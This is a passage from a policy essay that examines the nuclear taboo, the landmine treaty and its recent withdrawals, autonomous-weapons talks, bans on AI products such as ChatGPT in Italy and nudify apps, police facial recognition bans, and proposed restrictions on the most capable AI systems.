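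Deterrence could explain why the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other, so in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) the political scientist Nina Tannenwald looked at wars in which America's enemy had no nuclear weapons, including those in Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf. She argues that a taboo, a growing sense that nuclear weapons were unacceptable, held American leaders back. Some leaders resented it, and in 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed privately that the taboo would have to be destroyed. Tannenwald credits anti-nuclear campaigners, non-nuclear governments, the UN and the moral views of some leaders with strengthening it.

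The other explanations are still partly plausible. North Korea and North Vietnam had powerful allies, and American commanders often doubted that nuclear weapons would achieve much. Before the Gulf War in 1991, General Colin Powell had his staff study the use of nuclear weapons against Iraqi troops in the desert, and found that it would take a considerable number of them to damage even one dispersed division.

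Survey experiments suggest that the American public does not share the taboo very deeply. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked respondents about a terrorist laboratory that the United States could destroy with nuclear or conventional weapons. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to work, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work.

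Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) gave respondents a harsher choice. In its scenario, Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier and the United States invades. The president can continue the invasion, with the likely loss of 20,000 American soldiers, or try to force a surrender by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city and killing 100,000 civilians. About 56% of respondents preferred the bomb, and about 48% still did when the expected civilian deaths rose to 2 million. When a conventional air raid that would also kill 100,000 civilians replaced the bomb, about two thirds preferred the raid. Some people therefore did object specifically to nuclear weapons, but the difference was only about 11 percentage points.

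These results don't refute Tannenwald, because she mainly studied leaders and because survey respondents don't have to live with the consequences of their answers. But if most voters would accept a nuclear strike to save American soldiers, the taboo depends on what officials believe is right and what they expect other governments to think. The public might not stop a leader who saw nothing wrong with a strike and didn't expect other governments to condemn it.

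### The campaign against landmines

An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on it, whether a soldier during the war or a farmer 20 years later. In the early 1990s campaigners estimated that mines killed or injured about 26,000 people a year. Six organisations, including Human Rights Watch and a group of American Vietnam veterans, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992.

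*Reversing the Gun Sights* (Price, 1998) describes how campaigners against landmines attached their demand to a rule that armies already accepted, that a weapon must be able to distinguish soldiers from civilians. The campaigners also shifted the burden of proof, so that governments had to show why they needed mines. A 1996 Red Cross study of past conflicts found little evidence that mines had decided battles. Moral argument won enough agreement for a ban, and a claim about military usefulness was part of that argument.

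The first attempt to ban anti-personnel landmines, through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), failed. Members of this 1980 treaty decide by consensus, and in 1996 they agreed only on weak restrictions. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited willing governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months and sign a complete ban. Unlike CCW members, the negotiators of this ban could outvote objectors. They refused an American request for an exception in Korea, and the United States stayed out. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 122 countries signed on 3 and 4 December 1997.

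The Mine Ban Treaty seems to have influenced some governments that never joined. Adam Bower's *Norms without the Great Powers* (2017) argues that the treaty drew the United States close to its terms. The US had stopped exporting mines in 1992 and making them in 1997, and it did not lay them on any scale in Afghanistan or Iraq. Some of these changes came before the treaty, so the campaign for it deserves part of the credit. China reported cutting its stock sharply, and the legal trade in mines nearly vanished. Other non-members behaved as before. India and Pakistan mined their border heavily after a crisis in 2001, and Russia has laid enormous numbers of mines across Ukraine. In 2024 the United States supplied mines to Ukraine, which was a member of the treaty.

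According to Global Rift, Landmine Monitor, the campaign's research project, counted at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2025, the most since 2020. Comparing this count of recorded cases with the old estimate of 26,000 would be misleading, because the estimate was a guess at the total.

### Five members leave

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention. They said the threat from Russia had grown and their armies needed more freedom in how they defended NATO's eastern border. Finland followed. Members can leave with six months' notice. Lithuania's exit took effect on 27 December 2025 and Finland's on 10 January 2026, according to UNN's *Finland officially withdrew from the Ottawa Convention*. Poland's exit, the last of the five, took effect on 20 February. About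 160 countries remain in the treaty.

Finland is going furthest. It had destroyed about a million mines by 2015 to comply with the treaty. *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026) reports that it now plans to make a million new ones. The Finnish army expects the first in 2027, and its inspector of engineers, Colonel Riku Mikkonen, has promised to use them "only in emergency conditions", according to Gamereactor's *Finland to acquire landmines and begin military training after treaty exit*. *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines* (Overton, 2026) argues that the plan threatens civilians and erodes decades of humanitarian progress.

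Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the treaty does not let a member's withdrawal take effect while that member is at war. In July 2025 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy nevertheless signed what *Finland finally withdraws from the convention banning anti-personnel mines* (Dzheripa, 2026) describes as a law on withdrawal. Zelenskyy noted that Russia had never joined, and his foreign ministry argued that Ukraine had joined before Russia's aggression began and that the treaty limited its right to defend itself. Ukraine now treats the treaty as "suspended" until the war ends. Global Rift reports that legal experts, the UN and Canada dispute this because the treaty makes no provision for suspension.

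These governments argued that a dangerous neighbour made mines necessary, not that mines were harmless. Finland's promise about emergencies also implies that using them still needs justification. Part of the injunctive norm may therefore have survived in countries that gave up the rule, although any mines they laid could still injure farmers.

The governments that left the mine ban treaty had changed their view of how likely Russia was to attack and how useful mines would be if it did. A simple threshold model, in which members leave because too many others have stopped complying, doesn't fit these exits, since most members still complied and Russia had never joined. But fear of Russia doesn't fully explain which countries left. Norway also borders Russia, and it stayed, saying that leaving would weaken the stigma against mines elsewhere. Staying was also easier for Norway because its border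 with Russia is much shorter than Finland's.

### Do states give up only what they don't need?

Sceptics argue that military usefulness explains all these cases. They think governments ban weapons that generals don't want, keep the ones generals do want, and change their minds when a weapon becomes useful again.

Jeffrey Legro's *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) tests this against the Second World War, when governments had accepted limits on several forms of warfare.

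| Form of warfare | Limit in 1939 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines sinking merchant ships without warning | A 1936 agreement required them to get crews to safety first | Germany dropped the limit within months, and the United States within hours of Pearl Harbor |
| Bombing cities | No treaty in force, but promises of restraint | Britain and Germany were bombing each other's cities by late 1940 |
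| Gas on the battlefield | The 1925 Geneva Protocol | The main powers in Europe did not use it against each other |

The submarine rule was about as clear as the gas rule, so having a law can't explain why only the gas rule held. Legro attributes the difference to the culture of each armed service, meaning its settled ideas about how to fight. The German navy saw submarines as a weapon against trade. The British navy saw them as support for the battle fleet and was slower to use them against merchant ships. The Royal Air Force had built its identity around long-range bombing. No major army had made gas central to its plans.

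In 1940 British commanders thought gas useful enough to plan to spray it on German troops if they landed on the beaches, which would have been a first use. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but Hitler's advisers wrongly told him that the Allies probably had them too. Fear of retaliation explains some of the restraint, and poor preparation explains more. But armies were poorly prepared partly because politicians and officers disliked a weapon that governments had agreed not to use. If the ban contributed to that dislike, it helped make gas less useful, and sceptics who treat poor preparation as an alternative explanation are pointing to something the ban helped cause.

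The 1995 ban on blinding lasers fits the sceptical view better. Members of the CCW agreed not to use lasers designed to blind people permanently before any army had widely deployed them. The United States had been developing lasers that could damage eyes, and a Chinese company was offering one for sale. Campaigners and the Red Cross argued that deliberately blinding soldiers was inhumane, and the Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted system that October. But the ban lets armies keep nearly all the laser uses they valued, such as measuring distance, guiding bombs and disabling sensors, even if these sometimes blind someone. No use of the banned lasers in battle has been well documented, though nobody knows how many armies would have wanted such weapons without the ban.

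Military usefulness seems to predict which weapons governments will agree to give up better than it predicts which ones they will use. Nuclear weapons are extremely powerful and have not been used in war for eighty years, but the states that have them have kept them. A weapon's usefulness also varies by state. Countries with nuclear weapons and precise missiles could easily do without gas in 1993, while the Syrian government, short of soldiers and fighting in cities, found it useful.

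### Autonomous weapons

Once someone activates a lethal autonomous weapon, it can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), its operator may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. A remotely piloted drone isn't an autonomous weapon if a person selects its targets and decides to attack them. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and limits on the rest.

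Members of the CCW have discussed these weapons since 2014, and their promises have slowly become more definite. In 2021 they agreed only to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures (Human Rights Watch, *Killer Robots*, 2021). In 2023 they asked a group of experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025).

The experts adopted their report by consensus in September 2026. It describes what an autonomous weapon is, affirms that obeying international law requires human control and judgment, and includes restrictions on systems that can't comply with that law. Russia, the United States and others insisted on cuts, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final text no longer mentions ethics, the design and development of the weapons, or whether their behaviour is predictable. Omitting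 design and development matters because a rule that covers only use, like the 1925 gas protocol, would leave governments free to build up stocks.

The CCW's review conference in November was supposed to decide what came next. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a set of rules. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026), while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". Early on 21 November the conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years.

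The expert group will recommend whether that instrument should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was "still open" (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). But any of the CCW's 128 members can block an agreement (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026), so the text is likely to reflect what the least willing members will accept.

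States agreed to ban blinding laser weapons in the same forum in 1995 because the leading powers had little to lose. Autonomous weapons are harder to ban because those powers are investing heavily in them and activists say that armies have already used some in war. States would be most likely to reach consensus on a narrow ban, perhaps on systems too unpredictable for commanders to want, but such a ban would also do the least to change which weapons armies use.

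Supporters could instead leave the CCW, as Canada did with landmines, and write a stronger treaty among themselves. In October, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, though voting for such a resolution commits a government to much less than joining a treaty. Russia and the United States would probably stay out. The landmine treaty shows that such a ban can still influence some outsiders, and that members may leave if they come to fear one of the others. (The section "Restrictions on the most capable AI systems" covers proposals for treaties on advanced AI more generally.)

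## Bans on AI products and uses

A government can enforce a ban on a commercial AI product in its own courts, but only against people and companies it can reach. A single app may involve a developer abroad, an American app store, a payment firm and millions of users. Lawmakers have to decide which of them the ban covers and what it forbids each of them to do.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, because it saw no legal basis for collecting so much data to train ChatGPT. By the next day OpenAI had made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy. The order bound only OpenAI, so Italians who still managed to use ChatGPT were not breaking it.

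The block came suddenly and in one country, which let economists compare Italy with its neighbours. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied about 8,200 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Their preferred measure was whether a programmer published a finished version of a program, called a release, on a given day. They compared the first Monday and Tuesday after the block with the Monday and Tuesday before it. Among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, the result in percentage points was

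change in Italy − change elsewhere = −1.0 − 0.2 = −1.2

About 2.4% of these programmers published a release on an average day, and the block seemed to halve that rate. The difference was no longer significant from the Wednesday onwards. Italian Google searches for tools that bypass blocks jumped on the first working day, and use of one such tool was about 9% higher that week than the researchers' model predicted. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that programmers had lost time looking for a way round the block.

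The evidence for this fall in output was weak. Three other measures of the same programmers' activity did not change significantly, and nothing changed detectably among programmers who listed no organisation.

A year later, the same economists replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They studied more than 36,000 programmers over the four working days before and after the block began, added Spain to the comparison countries, and changed the main measure to whether a programmer did any productive work on GitHub on a given day. Overall, the block had no significant effect on the quantity or quality of output. But programmers who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later were about 10% more likely to do productive work in the first two days, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. Those who had joined earlier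 resolved slightly fewer reported problems.

Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes, which they were less able to spot, or that the chatbot had distracted them. The two papers measured different things, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but the first gives the impression that the block briefly harmed programmers and the second that it briefly helped some of them.

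The economists kept the evidence on bypassing in the revision, but call it tentative. A search shows that someone was interested in getting round the block, but not whether they did. Italians could also switch legally to rival chatbots or to coding assistants that ran on OpenAI's models, so the study can't show what would happen if a government banned all such tools.

OpenAI restored access in late April, after adding an age check for Italian users and a form for objecting to the use of personal data. The authority had wanted changes of this kind, so whether the changes protected people's privacy is a fairer test of the block than how much Italians used ChatGPT in April.

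### Laws against fake nude images

Apps that make fake nude images are a better test of whether a ban can change norms, because lawmakers want people to regard using the apps as wrong. These "nudify" apps alter a photograph of a real person to show them naked or in a pornographic video. Laws differ mainly in whether they apply to the person who makes the image, the person who shares it or the company that supplies the tool.

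| Rules | Making an image of an adult | Sharing it | Supplying the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2026 | Banned, but probably not for private individuals | Left to other laws | Banned |
| US federal law, from May 2025 | Not covered | Crime | Not covered |
| England and Wales | Crime since February 2026 | Crime since January 2024 | Government promised a ban in December 2025 |
| Apple's and Google's store rules | Not covered | Not covered | Store may remove the app |

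The EU's ban comes from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, the bloc's main law on artificial intelligence. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may sell, put into service or use an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without the person's explicit consent. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026) sets out this wording. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

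The ban covers developers who intend their product to make such images. The law firm Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* explains that it also covers developers whose product foreseeably and repeatably makes them, unless they have taken reasonable precautions. This second rule matters for general image generators. Around the start of 2026, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, briefly let users undress real people in photographs, including Sweden's deputy prime minister. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the ban doesn't cover an edit to an existing image if the edit exposes no more of the person and doesn't change any sexual activity shown.

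The ban on "use" probably covers fewer people than it seems to, because the AI Act generally exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes. A teenager who uses AI to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph is therefore mainly a matter for national criminal law. A separate 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalize, by June 2027, publishing such images where they are likely to cause serious harm.

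The American Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish a fake intimate image of someone without their consent, or to threaten to. Since May 2026, websites that host users' posts have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. Neither rule bans making such images or selling apps that generate them. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, argued when the EU's ban on such apps began that removing images after the harm is done isn't nearly enough, according to *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*.

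California has gone further than federal law. Under a state law that took effect in January 2026, a company can be liable if it keeps supplying a service whose main purpose is making sexual deepfakes. The company has 30 days to stop after receiving evidence of what the service does.

English law makes the user the main offender. It is a crime to make such an image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to make it, even if nobody shares it. Older laws against child sexual abuse material already covered images of under-18s.

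Apple and Google had rules against nudify apps before most legislators did. IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans* reports that Google Play prohibits apps that claim to undress people and that Apple prohibited "overtly sexual or pornographic material". In October 2026, Apple added an explicit ban on apps that generate intimate images without consent.

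### Visits, downloads and disguised apps

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches online harm, estimated that social networks sent more than 5.7 million visits to the ten leading nudify apps and websites between December 2025 and March 2026 (Indian Express, 2026). YouTube accounted for about 1.8 million of these and X for 1.3 million, although YouTube's rules forbid both sexual content and links to it. The number of visits does not measure how many images were made, because one person may visit many times and others may leave without making anything. But people who follow a link to such a site have probably at least considered making an image, so visits are a more specific measure of interest than downloads of photo editors.

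The Tech Transparency Project, an American campaign group that investigates technology companies, searched the Apple and Google app stores three times in 2026. It tested the apps on photographs of women, using artificial ones in October. *Broken Promises* describes the first test, *Dangerous by Design* the second, and *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026) the third. The January download and revenue totals come from 9to5Mac, and the April totals come from eWeek's *Apple, Google Face Scrutiny as ‘Nudify’ Apps Hit 483M Downloads*.

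| Test | What the group searched for | Downloads of the apps it found | Their revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Terms such as "nudify" and "undress" | 705 million | $117 million |
| April 2026 | Terms such as "nudify", "undress" and "deepnude" | 483 million | $122 million |
| October 2026 | The same kind of terms, plus "face swap", "AI photo editor" and others | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion |

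These totals do not form a trend. Total downloads of a fixed set of apps can only rise, so the fall between January and April means the two tests found different apps. The increase in October mostly reflects the wider search, which added popular photo and video editors.

The download totals don't measure abuse either. Suppose 500 million people download a photo editor and one in 1,000 uses it to undress someone, while a million people download a nudify app and half of them use it that way. Each app then has 500,000 abusive users, but the editor adds 500 times as many downloads to the total. The October figure of 5.5 billion downloads for the 135 apps includes people who used them for ordinary photo editing.

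The tests are much better evidence of how well the stores enforce their own rules. In April, about 40% of the apps in the top search results could undress women, and the stores ran advertisements for such apps. In October, the group set up four accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy, two of them with parental controls. All four could download dozens of apps that produced nude images. Both stores blocked searches for "nudify" and "undress" but not for more innocent terms that led to the same kind of app. The stores also based age ratings on developers' descriptions of their own content. Apps that the stores later removed still worked on the test phones.

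Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown universities found the same problem when they tested 155 face-swapping apps. According to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used*, 109 could make nude images of real people, and another 16 refused some attempts but not others. Those refusals suggest that developers can build safeguards into these apps, even if the safeguards are unreliable.

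Other developers hide what their apps do. On 2 November 2026 *WIRED*, drawing on work by the European non-profit AI Forensics, described a network of more than 400 sexual deepfake apps and websites that posed as products such as pet-photo editors and language tutors. IBTimes Australia's *Hundreds of Innocent-Looking AI Apps Secretly Hid Sexual Deepfake Tools* reports that the apps showed different content to different users, so store reviewers could approve one version while customers saw another. Arriving through an advertisement on Facebook or Instagram seemed to be one trigger for the hidden version. Apple removed 19 of the apps after *WIRED* contacted it, and Google had already removed most of those in its store.

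AI Forensics found 27 of these apps on Google Play in September, with about 350,000 downloads in total. That is far fewer than 5.5 billion, but a much higher share of them probably came from people who wanted to make sexual images. Thomas points out in *Des applications ordinaires cachaient des fonctions de deepfake* that the figure of 400 includes both apps and websites, and doesn't show how many such apps remain in the stores.

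### Whether use or opinion has changed

In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudify websites. By the following June, his office said, ten were offline or no longer accessible in California. A month later, Mantzarlis (2025) and the researcher Santiago Lakatos reviewed 85 such sites in *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* and concluded that the business as a whole had adapted to closures. Closures alone can't show the lawsuit's effect, because customers may have moved to the surviving sites or to apps. Working out what share of use moved would require usage figures for all these sites and apps from before and after the lawsuit.

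The EU ban is too recent for such a comparison. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reports research by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, which found that nine of the ten most popular nudify websites in the EU were still accessible on the ban's first day. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the authorities that are supposed to enforce the AI Act. The lack of regulators on one day is weak evidence of the ban's eventual effect, but researchers can use the website count as a baseline for next year.

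Most young people already think deepfake nudes are harmful. Thorn, an American child-protection charity, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), and 84% said the images harm the person shown. About 2% said they had made one. Believing that the images hurt people is at least one reason to disapprove of them, though it is not quite the same as believing they are wrong.

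British adults were less united when the consultancy Crest Advisory surveyed 1,700 people for the police in 2025. Thirteen percent saw nothing wrong with making and sharing sexual deepfakes of someone without consent, and another 12% felt neutral. Sharing them had by then been a crime in England and Wales for over a year. Neither survey can show whether a law changed anyone's opinion, because each measured opinion only once.

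Rebecca Umbach, Nicola Henry and colleagues surveyed over 16,000 people in ten countries for *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024). About 1.8% admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share synthetic intimate images of someone without their consent. They included people in countries with relevant laws, which the researchers took as a sign that laws alone are not enough to deter it. The laws may still have had some effect, since more people might have done it without them. People may also be less willing to admit to something after it becomes a crime.

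If disapproval is already this common, a ban can do more to reveal it than to create it. A boy who thinks his friends would find a fake nude of a classmate funny might learn otherwise from a law, just as Britons learnt from the lockdown that others supported strict measures. But the EU ban also followed public outrage over Grok. The European Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* (2026) shows that national governments and the European Parliament both took it up the following March. If Europeans disapprove more strongly in a few years, researchers will find it hard, as in Sweden, to separate the law's effect from the change in opinion that produced the law.

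### Police facial recognition

Some bans on AI apply to the government. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police and other departments from using facial recognition, software that matches a face in a picture against a database. The ordinance also banned them from using information that others had obtained with it. Boston, Portland in Oregon and several other cities passed bans in the next few years, mainly out of concern about mass surveillance and about errors that disproportionately affected black people. Portland also banned private businesses from using the technology in places open to the public.

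Police can get round a ban on facial recognition by asking a neighbouring force to run the search. In 2024 Douglas MacMillan reported in *The Washington Post* that San Francisco police had asked outside agencies to run at least five searches since the city's ban, and that police in Austin, Texas, had received the results of at least 13. San Francisco police said none of their requests had produced a match.

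These numbers are small for cities of that size, if the police would otherwise have searched routinely. But they include only requests that left a written record, and an officer who knows a search is forbidden has a reason not to write it down. Other officers are best placed to report an illegal search, but they may want the same suspect caught.

New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020 and partly reversed the ban in July 2022, when violent crime was rising. The new rules let police use it to search for suspects in violent crimes but not to track people through live cameras. In 2025 *The Washington Post* revealed that officers had for two years been receiving live facial recognition alerts from a privately run camera network, a supplier the rules did not name.

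It is harder to judge whether the bans did good, partly because their supporters wanted to prevent wrongful arrests and surveillance, while their opponents worried about crime. Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues compared 268 American cities in *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2024). They found that murder and other serious violence fell where police adopted the technology, without a rise in racial disparities in arrests for violence. If that is right, a ban gives up a reduction in serious violence. But police forces that buy new software may improve in other ways at the same time, and the study evaluated adoption, so it can't show directly what happens when a city gives the technology up.

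Detroit restricted police use of facial recognition instead of banning it. Its police had wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in 2020 after a false match, and in a 2024 settlement the city agreed that police would not arrest anyone based on a match alone. These rules target the harm more narrowly than a ban would, but leave the cameras and databases in place.

The EU restricts both the police and their suppliers. Since February 2025, police may not use AI to identify people in public in real time, except for purposes such as preventing a specific terrorist attack. The same law bans tools that build facial recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet, according to Malay Mail's *EU regulators detail eight harmful AI practices to be banned* (2025). Police who wanted another organisation to run a search for them would therefore have fewer databases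 available.

### Whom to penalise

A law against making fake nude images applies whatever tool a person uses, so a new or disguised app doesn't weaken it. It also binds the person who decides to do harm. The experiments on norms give some reason to think that binding individuals matters, since a duty to vote changed what Swiss citizens did, while a German law that bound only companies did not detectably change what shoppers thought they should buy. Australia's social media ban likewise penalises platforms rather than teenagers, who can still conclude that they have done nothing wrong.

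A ban on making such images is hard to enforce because people can make them in private, and a victim may learn of an image only if it spreads. Sharing is easier to punish because it leaves witnesses and evidence. Many offenders are schoolchildren, and Kahan's argument about reluctant officials suggests that teachers and police may overlook an offence if reporting it could give a 14-year-old a criminal record. A school suspension might deter more pupils than a prison sentence they don't expect a court to impose.

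A ban on supplying the tool takes effect before there is an image to remove. It works best against companies with a reputation and assets to lose. Philipp Hacker, a German law professor quoted in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), expects the EU ban to make large companies think harder about safeguards. The ban will probably do less against the network that *WIRED* described. Researchers linked that network to a company registered in Hong Kong, and at one point the network registered about 30 new app websites a week. Developers can easily start again because they can build on image-generating models that others have published.

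Such developers depend on companies that are fewer and easier to find than they are. Of the 85 websites that Mantzarlis examined, 62 used hosting or delivery services from Amazon or Cloudflare, and 53 let visitors sign in with a Google account. In May 2025 the largest website for sharing deepfake pornography closed permanently. Its operators said that a critical supplier had withdrawn. On the first day of the EU ban, the Commission used a separate law on online platforms to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudify apps off their services.

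A supplier that waits for complaints may always act too late. In June 2025, Meta promised new technology to detect ads for nudify apps. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* (2026) counted 11,336 such ads from February onwards. Meta eventually removed 86% of them, but the ads had already reached millions of people. Penalties for hosts and stores also encourage them to remove too much. An app store that feared a large fine could delete every face-swapping app, including those that block nude images.

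Payment firms can make the business less profitable even when they can't shut it down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a website costs $5,000 to launch and earns $1,000 a day.

| | Earnings before closure | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities close it after 30 days | $30,000 | $25,000 profit |
| Authorities close it after 4 days | $4,000 | $1,000 loss |
| Closed after 30 days, and 90% of payments blocked | $3,000 | $2,000 loss |

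Closing sites monthly would not discourage this developer, who could launch another at once. Authorities would have to cut off most of the money or close each site within five days, which is unrealistic when the developer is abroad. Mantzarlis estimated that the sites together earned up to $36 million a year, and found that some took card payments through well-known firms such as PayPal, directly or through an intermediary. Bruna Martins dos Santos of the human rights organisation Witness wants European regulators to oversee payment services as well as app stores and platforms.

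Cutting off payments doesn't stop free tools or developers who don't need the money. It also blocks an app's legitimate uses along with its harmful ones, because a payment firm can't tell whether a customer bought credits to restore a family photograph or to make a fake nude of a colleague. Only the developer can see what users ask the app to do, so the EU's requirement of reasonable precautions suits general-purpose editors better than a ban on hosting or payment.

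## Restrictions on the most capable AI systems

Developers of nudify apps often build on a model that someone else has trained and published. A government that fears worse uses of such models, like designing a biological weapon, may want to stop anyone from building the models. It has several options, which differ in when an authority can step in.

| What the rule forbids | Example | When an authority can act |
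|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Using AI to break into a computer network | After someone has tried it |
| A dangerous capability | Building an AI system that could overthrow a government | Once tests reveal the capability, usually after training |
| Training above a computing threshold | A training run of more than 10²⁵ operations | Before training starts |
| Release | Selling access to a model, or publishing its parameters | After training, but before outsiders have the model |

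Computing here means the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Ten thousand modern chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would together perform 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. An inspector who knows how many chips a company has can estimate in advance how much training it could do, but the total is only a rough guide to danger. A computing threshold can cover a large harmless model and miss a small dangerous one. A ban on dangerous capabilities addresses the danger directly, but tests usually reveal those capabilities only after the model has been built.

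*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an American bill proposed by Sanders and Casar, combines several of these rules. It would forbid AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, and some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison.

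When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill, Cappelletti (2026) wrote that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Democrats won both chambers in November, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, and Sanders plans to revive the bill in January (TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders pushes plan to ward off AI ‘catastrophe for humanity’*). But President Trump, whose administration has ruled out mandatory licences for new models, could veto it.

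In June 2026, without waiting for Congress, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. The department cited national security concerns but did not define them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

### Few laws ban a capability

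*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found 127 prohibitions on general-purpose AI in the laws, bills, guidance and national strategies of the European Union and 19 countries, none of which hosts a developer of the most capable models.

| What the prohibition addresses | Number | Legally binding | Names a way to detect breaches |
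|---|---|---|---|
| A use of AI | 90 | About half | About half |
| A capability of AI | 24 | About a fifth | About two fifths |
| An outcome | 13 | – | – |

Of the 127 prohibitions, 24 banned a capability, and only about five of those were binding. None of the 127 specified how capable a system had to be before the ban applied. Only one dealt with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none dealt with offensive hacking. Ten of the 24 capability bans came from the United Arab Emirates, where ethics guidelines say, for example, that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people.

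Bans on use are easier to write than capability bans because they can extend existing laws on fraud, privacy or child abuse. The jurisdictions in the sample also have little power over a company that trains its models abroad. The sample excludes the United States and China, where a capability ban would matter most, so it can't show how rare such bans are there. American law does include computing thresholds, but California's, set at 10²⁶ operations, imposes duties on developers and doesn't forbid training.

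In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on verifiable international prohibitions by the end of 2026, a deadline they seem likely to miss. Schwab and colleagues conclude that negotiators would find little national law on the most severe dangers that they could copy.

### Why AI development is hard to move

Unlike bootleggers, developers of the most capable AI need very scarce resources. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training such a model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips. A handful of factories make virtually all of the best chips, using machines and memory from a handful of suppliers. Relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. Few researchers can meaningfully advance the technology, so a government would struggle to recruit many of them in secret.

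Once somebody has trained a model, a few chips are enough to run it. The largest open-weight models, whose developers have published their parameters, take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. To enforce a ban on such a model after publication, a government has to find every copy.

Training also gets cheaper. Estimates that Barnett cites suggest that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model needs 10²⁷ operations today and the law forbids training runs above 10²⁵. Developers need a hundredfold improvement before they can train the model legally, which takes

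log 100 / log 3 = 4.2 years at the slow rate
log 100 / log 60 = 1.1 years at the fast rate

Developers are also learning to spread training across many smaller sites, which would let them avoid a limit on the size of any one data centre. And a rival state may refuse to restrict its own companies.

### A plan to keep the option open

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that favours a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development. His paper addresses the narrower question of whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided to.

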